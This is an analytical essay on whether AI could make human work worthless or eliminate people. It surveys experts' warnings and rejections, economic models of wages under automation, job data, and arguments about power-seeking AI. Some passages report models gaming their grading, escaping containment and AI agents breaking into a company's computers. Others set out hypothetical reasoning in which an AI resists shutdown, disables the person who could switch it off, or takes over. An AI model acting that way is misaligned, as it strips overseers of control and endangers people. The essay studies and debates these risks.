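Hinton's main fear is that AI will take over. University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) quotes him on three kinds of harm, beginning with criminals who use AI for things like cybercrime. Goldberg (2026) quotes him describing another as "AI itself taking over because it's a better form of intelligence". In June, according to the headline of Lichtenberg's *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (2026), he described the new systems as beings that would soon be much smarter than people. His fear of takeover has little to do with whether people are still useful. He often talks about lost jobs, and appeared with Sanders in November 2025 to discuss them, but he treats unemployment as a separate problem.

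Geoffrey Hinton helps to organise the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety held in Toronto every autumn. The speaker in November 2026 was Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training AI systems on human feedback. He opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are pursuing goals and making the decisions, and anybody who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

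Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in the transition, or soon afterwards if humanity could not keep the environment habitable. The claim in Wells's subtitle, that AI "will probably kill most of us", is considerably stronger. Christiano attributed the deaths to a struggle for control or a damaged planet, and did not describe anyone deciding that people had become surplus. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he expects trouble because companies train AI systems by rewarding high scores rather than real help, and the models learn to game the grading. Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

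Christiano also said of the laboratories' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who signed the pause letter, is more pessimistic. In his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he argues that nobody has shown that controlling a superintelligence is possible. On a podcast in September 2025, he also forecast 99 percent unemployment. The two claims don't depend on each other, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would be dangerous even in a country with full employment.

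Alexandr Wang's warning is narrower. In the passage that Giella quotes, he doubted that humanity could keep control over superintelligence or over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly builds better AI with nobody limiting the process. He did not say there what would happen to people afterwards. The warning is still notable from a senior Meta executive, because the company's leaders had not signed the extinction statement three years earlier.

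The Catholic Church approaches the subject through work and dignity. Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had taken his name partly from Leo XIII, who wrote about the conditions of industrial workers in 1891, and that AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note published that January under his predecessor, mentions in its discussion of weapons that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Its passages on work warn instead that a few will gain while many grow poor. The note also directly rejects the step from "of no use" to "of no worth", because it holds that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements. Someone who believes this has reason to feed people whose work nobody needs, and to worry about owners of the machines who believe otherwise.

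### Sanders

Sanders is the most prominent politician to have taken up the warning, and his emphasis has changed over time. On 10 August 2026 he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, telling them to "stop building machines that humans cannot control" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*). All three companies had published commitments to stop or slow down if their systems became too risky to control, and Sanders asked them to "stand by your words". He wrote that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not.

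He cited recent evidence. Researchers had used AI to design new viruses, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed cases of models acting outside the closed environments meant to hold them. A week earlier, OpenAI had slowed the release of its next model because internal tests could not rule out a critical ability to carry out cyberattacks. None of this evidence is about machines making people redundant, since an AI system that helps someone make a virus is dangerous whether or not it can also do people's work.

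More than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories had meanwhile signed a petition asking the US government to help build an international mechanism for pacing AI development. They shared much of Sanders's worry but argued that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. If they are right, the appeal to three chief executives was unlikely to work, and the threat of legislation at the end of the letter mattered more.

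By September Sanders had a more dramatic example, the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which he described in his essay *Pause AI Development NOW*. He and Greg Casar introduced their bill that month.

In his Senate speech of 1 December, Sanders grouped the fears together as a "national emergency". He said he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than people, and that recent failures of banking, air travel and email might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns" in services that society needs to survive. The outages were weak support for his warning because, as Giella notes, the administration maintained that they were not major coordinated cyberattacks.

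Sanders also compared AI with ordinary products. If a toy injured children, the government would investigate the manufacturer, and any state would shut a restaurant whose food made its customers sick. But in both examples the authorities act after somebody has been harmed, and Sanders thinks that would be too late with AI. A new medicine would have suited his argument better, because a drug company must show that a drug is safe before selling it.

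Sanders admitted in the speech that he is "not an expert". He relied on quotations from researchers and chief executives, so he adds nothing to their claims about what the machines will do. He also quotes the industry's leaders when they predict danger, though he has named Musk and Altman among the "AI oligarchs" whom nobody should trust with decisions about AI. These positions are in some tension, but they can be consistent, because people are often more believable when they speak against their own product. That argument still needs some explanation of why industry leaders would do so.

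Sanders speaks from his own convictions about what owners might do with the machines. He has campaigned against concentrated wealth for decades, and he wants more public ownership of AI so that it works for "working people, not just the people on top". AI fits easily into what he already believed, which is a reason for some caution about how readily he accepted the warning, but that doesn't make him wrong about money and power.

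### Those who reject it

Yann LeCun is the best-qualified opponent of the warning. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, and he was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. In June 2023 he told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines". He argues that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals competing for rank, but that intelligence alone doesn't produce this desire and engineers needn't build it into machines. He has also said that he is used to working with people cleverer than himself and sees no reason to feel threatened by cleverer machines.

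LeCun's argument is a serious answer to the chicken comparison. But a professor with brilliant students still has a salary and the backing of the university and the law, and the warning is about a world where people have lost that kind of advantage. Hinton's version doesn't require machines to have a wish to dominate, only a goal that is easier to reach with people out of the way. LeCun's argument also doesn't address Sanders's fear of the owners, who are human and may have evolved a wish to dominate.

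His other argument has held up less well. In 2024 he wrote that before people worried about controlling machines much smarter than themselves, they needed the beginnings of a design for one smarter than a house cat. He mainly meant that language models did not understand the physical world. Cats may still move around better than most robots, but OpenAI's agents didn't need that skill to break into a company's computers.

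Zuckerberg has long objected to the tone of the warning. In 2017 he called those who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" irresponsible, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Zuckerberg focused more on redundancy in his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". He said Meta would instead give everyone a superintelligence of their own to help them pursue what they cared about.

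He therefore takes seriously the possibility that other companies might make people redundant. He doesn't explain why an employer would hire a person with a personal superintelligence instead of just using the superintelligence. His proposal might make people's days more interesting without increasing their bargaining power. He did concede that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", a considerable change from his position in 2017.

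Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, wrote the most sweeping rejection, *Why AI Will Save the World*, in June 2023. He argued that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive", and that it has no goals of its own. Whether AI is alive seems irrelevant, since a guided missile isn't alive and can still kill. Companies also now sell AI agents because they pursue a goal for hours without supervision, whoever set it.

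President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. A hoax is a deliberate deception, so the remark is about whether the people giving the warning are honest, and it doesn't address what the machines could do.

### What they know and what they stand to gain

Andreessen makes a more careful version of the charge of dishonesty by comparing supporters of AI regulation to supporters of Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it wicked, while bootleggers wanted the ban because it let them sell liquor at a higher price. In his view, some supporters of AI regulation are sincere, and others are established companies hoping that costly rules will keep out competitors. LeCun made a similar accusation in October 2023, when he said that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were doing massive corporate lobbying.

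It is fair to suspect the heads of AI laboratories of giving the warning for publicity. They gave up nothing by signing a sentence about extinction, and it may even have advertised how powerful their products were. Delaying a product is better evidence of what a company believes, because the company gives up money to do it. OpenAI provided evidence of that kind when it slowed its model in August 2026, although the worry there was cyberattacks. That September, according to Giella, a former Anthropic employee wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". This fits the private conduct of many researchers better than the idea of a hoax does.

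The suspicion is much less convincing when applied to other speakers. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could talk freely about the dangers. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, as Wells notes, but told an audience that laboratories like OpenAI should stop part of their central work. Mullen and Fry would not obviously gain from a ban.

Giving the warning can also bring income and standing. The University of Toronto announced that Good Ventures, a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety work, had given US$700,000 towards Hinton's public advocacy. The Future of Life Institute and MIRI depend on donations from people who share their fears. This money is far less than AI companies stand to make, and the beliefs usually came before the money. But an organisation founded to prevent a catastrophe would find it awkward to announce that the catastrophe was unlikely.

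Those who reject the warning have more money at stake. Andreessen's fund profits from light regulation, and Zuckerberg sells technology that others want to ban. Musk stands out because his view changed along with his holdings. He founded his own AI company in the same month as the pause letter, and by 2026 he was making humanoid robots at Tesla and AI systems at SpaceX. The Economist remarked that his decision to be optimistic "conveniently serves his own interests". Musk's own explanation, which may also be true, is that he tried for years to slow AI down, ended up speeding it up by helping to found OpenAI, and concluded that nobody could stop it.

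Readers can use a public figure's interests to decide how closely to check an argument, but they still have to check it. Expertise helps more, but only with some steps of the argument. Hinton, Christiano and LeCun understand how neural networks learn, which is relevant to what machines will be able to do and whether anyone can control them, though they disagree even on those questions. That knowledge is less useful for predicting the labour market. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Nearly a decade later, American hospitals were short of radiologists.

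Computer scientists have no special authority on whether owners would go on feeding people who had nothing to sell, because that is a question about politics and character. Harari and Sanders have thought about such things for most of their working lives, but there has never been a society whose rulers needed nobody, so they have no example to point to.

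## Would human work become worthless?

Economists argue that people could stay employed even if machines became better at every job, provided there weren't enough machines to do all the work. They base this on comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still gain from trade by doing what they are least bad at.

Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applied the principle to AI with an example about a doctor. Smith, an American economics writer, supposed that an AI system could produce $1,000 of value in an hour of seeing patients, or $2,000 in an hour of electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour with patients and much less at anything else. (Smith gives no figure for the doctor's engineering, so the $20 below is only an illustration.)

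| Value produced in an hour | Medicine | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Human doctor | $200 | $20 |

If there is only one such system, its owner has to choose between using it for medicine and using it for engineering. An hour of medicine earns $1,000 but gives up $2,000 of engineering, so the owner does better to keep the system on engineering and let the doctor see the patients. Together they produce $2,200 an hour. If they swapped jobs, they would produce $1,020. To replace an hour of the doctor's work, the system would have to leave engineering for a fifth of an hour, giving up $400 of engineering for $200 of medicine.

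The doctor keeps the job because AI time is scarce. Smith's argument depends on a limit that applies to AI and not to people, and he thinks computing power is one, since human brains don't run on chips. When he republished the essay in 2026, he complained that most readers thought he had promised good jobs for ever. He had meant that such jobs were possible if such a limit held.

### The ceiling on wages

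Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worth making, but the worker may not earn enough from it to live on. Suppose that owners build so many AI systems that another hour of AI time can earn at most $500, rather than $2,000. Work that takes an AI a fifth of an hour then costs $100, so nobody will pay a doctor more than that to do it. In general, the wage for a task cannot stay above the cost of the computing power needed to do it.

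If a machine can do a clerk's work for $20 an hour and that cost halves every year, it falls to $10, then $5, then $2.50 after three years. If the clerk needs $3 an hour to pay for food and rent, the most an employer will pay drops below that after about two years and nine months. At the three-year point, an employer could still save ten cents an hour by hiring the clerk at $2.40, but that wage is less than the clerk needs. Working longer hours would help only briefly. A clerk who needs $24 a day could earn it at $2.50 an hour by working nine hours and 36 minutes, but a year later it would take more than 19 hours.

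Employers would probably stop hiring somewhat earlier, because people need supervision and office space, and somebody has to correct their mistakes. Those costs can easily exceed ten cents an hour. Steve Newman replied to Smith in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that the principle, like most economic models, relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when conditions differ too much from those it was made for.

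The halving in the clerk's story may not continue. Smith points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, which suggests that computing power has its own bottlenecks. The $3 may not stay fixed either, because machines that cheap would make many other goods cheaper. The clerk goes hungry only if food and housing depend on something machines can't easily multiply, such as land or energy.

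Smith takes seriously the possibility that the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or even food. He mentions two partial precedents: farming companies that use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and the growing of cash crops in India, which people think worsened a famine that killed millions in the late nineteenth century. He expects governments to step in before AI causes anything similar. In the 2026 version, he wrote that the real economic danger was that AI would take too much land and energy, rather than the loss of jobs.

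### Restrepo's economy

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what happens to wages in the long run if the ceiling applies to every kind of work. He assumes that machines become able to do all valuable work, a condition he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that computing power grows without limit. The machines can be inefficient, as long as each kind of work takes a finite amount of computing power.

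He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work that the economy must keep expanding if it is to go on growing, and his likely examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work is work that can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without its price rising out of control. He suggests that this may include hospitality, literature, customer support and the work of judges, and perhaps of academic economists. (In Restrepo's July 2025 draft the term was "accessory" work.)

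Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, meaning work that growth depends on. If only people did some of that work, its output would stay fixed while the machines' output kept expanding, and the shortage would grow until machines took it up too. Comparative advantage seems to imply that people and machines should each specialise, but something similar happens when a huge country trades with a tiny one. The huge country makes both goods, and its costs set the price at which the tiny one sells.

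From then on, a worker doing bottleneck work earns the value of the computing power that the worker saves:

wage = A × (computing power needed to do the worker's job)

Here A is the output that one more unit of computing power produces. People in supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than this formula gives, because at a higher wage automating their work would be profitable. Wages don't fall to zero, since computing power always has other uses, but they stop rising with the economy.

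Smith claims that AI time becomes ever more expensive as society grows richer, "without limit". But in Restrepo's model, when computing power limits automation, its value per unit falls as it becomes more plentiful, then settles at a constant level. A constant ceiling on pay is better for workers than the clerk's falling one, but it doesn't support Smith's hope that people's pay will keep rising.

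In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income shrinks towards nothing as computing power grows. If H is the computing power needed to replicate everybody's work and Q is the computing power of all machines, labour's share can't exceed H ÷ (Q + H). Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. On those figures, ten billion people perform at most 10^28 operations a second, while machines might reach 10^54 in the very long run. When he wrote, the world's computers performed roughly 10^21, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The result therefore concerns a remote limit, and Restrepo gives no date for it.

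Workers' share of income can shrink without making them poorer if total income grows. Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If some workers separated from the rest of the economy and went on producing as they used to, they would earn their old wages, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much to take part. The proof doesn't hold if those workers also need scarce land and energy, because they would have to outbid the machines' owners for them.

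Restrepo thinks the problem is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people own land as well as their labour. People as a whole do own the land, but a tenant with no savings owns only their labour.

He also denies that AGI would make labour redundant. Human skills would still save scarce computing power, so people in his model can still earn a living. But the paper takes its title from his closing point that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, whereas in the AGI economy nobody would miss them.

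### When wages collapse

Restrepo mostly describes where the economy ends up. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, then both at the University of Virginia, describe how it gets there, and wages crash in some of their scenarios. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines take over the tasks that need the least first and move steadily towards those that need the most.

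As businesses invest in more machines, wages tend to rise for the tasks that only people can do, because production needs those tasks as well as the machines. But whenever machines become able to do another task, the people who used to do it compete for the tasks that remain, which pushes wages down. The four scenarios differ in how quickly machines take over tasks and whether any are left for people at the end.

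| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1 percent a year and never run out | Rise with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| Bout of automation | Shrink suddenly, then slowly, and never run out | Collapse, then recover from about year nine |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None after five years | Collapse after about three years |

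It is possible to work out from their parameters how bad a collapse would be. In the simulations, while labour is scarce,

output = A ÷ [F²/K + (1 − F)²/L]

where F is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K is the stock of machines and other capital, L is labour, and A is general productivity. With their starting values (F = 0.608, K = 4.6, L = 1 and A = 0.5), an extra unit of labour adds about 1.4 units of output, and this is the wage. After the collapse the wage equals A, or 0.5, a little over a third of where it began. It stays there while the economy grows by 18 percent a year. If the stock of capital stayed at its starting level, this would happen once machines could do about 82 percent of tasks, well before they could do everything.

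Machines become able to do every kind of work both in Restrepo's model and in Korinek and Suh's two AGI scenarios, but Restrepo's workers gain while Korinek and Suh's lose most of their pay. The main reason is that the models start with different economies. Restrepo's has people and no computing power, so his workers can't end up worse off than they would be without the machines. Korinek and Suh's workers start with a large wage premium, because a great deal of capital is useless without them, and they lose it. The wage of 0.5 is also exactly what a worker in their model would produce with no machines at all. A truck driver's present wage depends on having a truck, so Restrepo's guarantee doesn't mean that wages can't fall below their present level.

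In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) explains that the four scenarios differ mainly in their assumptions about how complex the hardest human tasks are and how fast AI advances. If there is a hardest task, machines eventually become able to do it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. Korinek and Suh think there may be one, because the brain's computing capacity is finite. If there is always a harder task, what happens to wages depends on the speed of automation. With their parameters, wages do best in the long run when the human share of tasks shrinks by 9 percent a year. Above 18 percent a year, wages collapse even though some tasks always remain that only people can do.

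Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals that earns a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour is no longer scarce after about 25 years. Smith's worry about land and energy is therefore relevant to both papers. But none of the three writers has evidence of how complex the hardest human task is.

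### Work that people want people to do

Customers sometimes want a human to do the work even when a machine could do it better. Computers have played better chess than the world champion since the late 1990s, but audiences still watch human grandmasters. If a customer is paying for a human to do the job, computing power can't provide a substitute, so the ceiling on wages doesn't apply.

A society might reserve some jobs for people even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough such jobs would keep wages growing after full automation became technically possible.

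Restrepo is more doubtful. He asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI system performed as well as the best therapists in the world, was available at any hour and never got tired. He also asks whether parents would refuse better treatment for a sick child because it lacked "the human touch". He thinks enough computing power can make up for anything a machine lacks. This is persuasive about medicine, where people mostly want to get well, but less so about funerals or juries, where it may matter to people that the speaker or juror is human.

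A small share of a very rich economy could pay for a lot of this work. If output grew tenfold and people spent 5 percent of it on services from other people, those services would be worth half of today's output, which is not far below what all workers now earn. But once most income went to the owners of machines, everyone else's wages would depend on how many human waiters, musicians and priests those owners wanted. The work might also support few people, as in chess, where only a small number of players make a good living.

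### The horses

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, suggested in 1983 that people might lose their work as horses did when tractors arrived and the horse's role in farming shrank and then disappeared. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose roughly sixfold between 1840 and 1900, while the railways spread, because horses were still needed to carry goods to and from the stations. Petrol engines had the opposite effect from steam engines, and the number fell from about 26 million in around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. The workers in Korinek and Suh's model are in a similar position, since machines make them more valuable until the machines can do nearly all of their work.

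Horses also had a comparative advantage, in pulling things, but it didn't save them. Smith's explanation is that keeping them took scarce resources that had other uses. Feed was getting cheaper, but stables took up valuable city land and horses needed people's time and care. Owners could make more money by using the land and time for something else. In terms of the clerk's example, the horse's work was still worth something, but less than the cost of keeping the horse.

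The comparison is weaker as a forecast of what would happen to people next. Unlike horses, whose earnings went to their owners, many people own houses, land or a pension invested in shares, and would gain as those rose in value. People can also vote to tax the owners of machines, though their votes might count for less once nobody needed their labour. Owners decided how many foals to breed, and the fall from 26 million horses to 3 million took longer than a horse usually lives, so fewer births could account for much of it. A decline of that kind among people would not count as elimination.

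Another common objection is that people, unlike horses, are the customers for whom the economy exists, so businesses would lose revenue by impoverishing them. This is less reassuring than the points about property and votes, because businesses produce for whoever has money, and a small number of rich owners could buy one another's products or spend their profits on more data centres. A firm that sells chips to these owners might be unaffected, even though firms that sell bread to the poor would suffer.

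### What has happened to jobs so far

Employment figures for the United States don't suggest that people are becoming redundant. Unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and unemployment fell only because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. Over the year, hourly wages rose by 3 percent and prices by 3.7 percent. These figures are ordinary, though not good, and they don't isolate the effect of AI. AI also creates jobs, and investment in it helped manufacturers to add 13,000.

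If AI were replacing workers at scale, the occupations most at risk should be shrinking as a share of all jobs. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab reported in an article for Brookings that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their October 2026 analysis again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

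The evidence of harm is stronger for people starting their careers. The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It compares workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed group. In the November 2025 version, which used data up to September 2025, the figure was 16 percent. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

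Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early and descriptive, and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap narrows when they allow for education, some of it opened before generative AI, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They also found no evidence of displacement across the economy.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), a survey-based study, found no comparable effect on unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. In the summer of 2026, their unemployment had not risen significantly, either compared with the previous four summers or relative to older graduates and young people without a degree. This remained true when the count included people who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one, whom the official figures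 leave out. Both studies could be right, because a graduate whom no software company will hire may find work in a shop or a school, and would then be missing from the exposed occupations without being unemployed.

Call centres should be among the first workplaces to show a large effect, because chatbots can answer customers' questions from start to finish. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, reports that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The number had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then fell behind. Half of the workers there who changed jobs moved into other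 customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay, and only 10.8 percent moved into better-paid fields such as software or technical support.

Employment grew in the Philippines, one of the industry's largest centres. Its contact centres and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, to reach 1.68 million, according to the economist JC Punongbayan in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This doesn't contradict Revelio's count, because jobs can grow in one country while falling worldwide, and the Philippine total includes back-office staff as well as telephone agents. AI may be helping to move the work there. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade across borders when language is no longer a barrier.

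Punongbayan warns against reading too much into growth as well. Firms may cut some jobs while adding others, and might have hired more people without AI. Declines are also hard to interpret. Jamaica's outsourcing sector lost a third of its jobs in two years, but the head of its trade association blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of available workers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). He had some incentive to blame causes other than AI, since an industry that admits chatbots can replace it will struggle to find customers.

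Even if AI caused the entire fall in Revelio's figures, one of the most exposed occupations in the world would have lost about one job in nineteen. General redundancy would mean that nurses, electricians and managers had also become more expensive than machines, and none of these studies found anything close to that. But healthy employment today doesn't rule out redundancy later. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise at first much as they do in the business-as-usual scenario, so no one could tell from the early years which scenario was under way.

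Pay may be a better early sign of human work losing its value than the number of jobs. If the cost of software were already setting a ceiling on wages, experienced people in the occupations most exposed to AI should be taking pay cuts to keep their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, up to June 2026, employment had adjusted rather than base pay.

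## Why would machines that do not need people eliminate them?

Even if machines made all human work worthless, it wouldn't follow that anyone or anything would want people dead. People don't kill animals just because they have no use for them. They have no use for most of the roughly 400,000 named species of beetle, yet they leave nearly all of them alone. Nor does being useful keep an animal safe, since people find chickens very useful and slaughter more than 70 billion of them a year.

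How people treat other species depends more on whether they value them, are harmed by them, or find them in the way than on whether they need them. China spends a lot of money on giant pandas, which do no work, because people are fond of them. Orangutans bothered almost nobody until companies wanted to grow oil palms where they lived. Health workers wiped out the smallpox virus because it killed people. A dairy cow's usefulness protects her somewhat, but only until somebody can make milk more cheaply without her.

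The warning therefore needs separate reasons why the machines, or their owners, would value people too little and also find them too expensive or too dangerous to leave alone.

### Means to almost any end

The standard argument for expecting AI to kill people applies even if people are still useful. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made it in 2008, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. He argued that, unless its designers were careful, the robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because doing so would help it win.

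The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012. He argued that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue some of the same instrumental goals, meaning things an agent seeks because they help with something else. These goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations. His examples were staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, and getting better technology and more resources.

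Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considered an AI system that is completely indifferent to people. It could burn plants and animals for energy. If it took the Sun's energy instead, the Earth would freeze, and people would die even if the AI had no use for their bodies. Soares added that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thought the first one would find it easier to kill everybody than to watch everybody forever. In that case, it would kill people because of what they could still do rather than because they were useless.

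Stuart Russell illustrated the argument with a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a probability p that a person will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone, and 1 if it can disable the person without penalty. Disabling the person is therefore the better plan however small p is, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or any dislike of people.

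The result follows from how Russell set up the problem, so the dispute is about whether real machines would resemble the robot. In *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* (Cashmore, 2026), the sociologist Ellis Cashmore describes a possible route to self-preservation that relies less on goals. He points out that living things survive without consciously wanting to, and suggests that an unfeeling AI system that rewrote its own code to compete for resources could similarly develop a tendency to preserve itself. That would require many varying systems, with the ones harder to switch off lasting longer.

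### Brakes on the coffee robot

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in 2019 that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the public argument that followed, which is still one of the clearest on the subject.

LeCun said he understood the coffee robot example but thought it belonged in a fantasy world, where people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and stupid enough to give it a moronic objective with no safeguards. He said a car without brakes would kill people too, which is why cars have brakes. In Russell's example, the equivalent of a brake would be a penalty h for harming someone. The robot then disables the person only if p, the chance that someone will switch it off, is greater than h. If p is 1 percent, a penalty of 0.02 is enough to stop it.

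This works as long as the penalty covers everything that matters. If it covers only injuries, the robot can lock the person in a cupboard. Russell answered that designers can't list in advance everything people care about, and that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, where he then worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, since Facebook must have stopped because clicks were the wrong objective. The example also supports LeCun's side, because the company noticed the problem and changed the objective. But Facebook's software had no means of resisting the change, and the correction came after years of use.

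Zador objected that killing people is seldom the best plan, even for a robot that cares only about coffee. Other people might retaliate, which would put the robot at greater risk than the off switch did. If the robot were powerful enough not to fear retaliation, it could put an impenetrable force field around the switch and leave everyone alive. Russell pointed out that he also wants to avoid a machine nobody can ever switch off. He was right, but Zador's point still counts against elimination in particular, because people might survive the loss of control that the force field leads to.

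LeCun also argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself. He said engineers can change a machine's objectives directly, which they can't do with a child or a corporation. He thought a superintelligence would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. He also argued that a machine built only to neutralise a rogue AI system would beat it, given similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists.

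The point about the coffee holds for errands, but companies also want AI to run businesses and do research, which have no natural end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that if a company's AI system settled for a modest result, the company would consider the system a failure and build a more persistent one. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the 2019 debate, thought Russell was worried that guardian machines would carry weapons and might have the wrong goals. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of getting the values right, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

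Russell answered a related objection in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal would also understand the problems it was causing people. Russell agreed that it might understand them very well, but argued that this would give it no reason to stop if nothing in its goal made those problems bad. He compared it to a self-driving car, which wouldn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it became a better driver.

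### How much power is enough

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts that power is useful and denies that much follows from this. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he separates three claims that people who give the warning often run together:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek it.
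- They would seek so much of it that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the law. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the idea unappealing. The argument for catastrophe depends on an AI system that cares so little about the consequences that it would accept the ruin of humanity to gain more power.

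A machine with slightly wrong goals would not necessarily eliminate people. A system that cared a little too much about whether people drank green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Researchers have found many real cases of wrong goals. For example, one agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, and that modern language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

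This test shows that GPT-4o could identify the right answer. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI system would do under pressure, with tools and a hard task. Russell's reply to Brooks applies too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, although they could presumably have explained why that was wrong.

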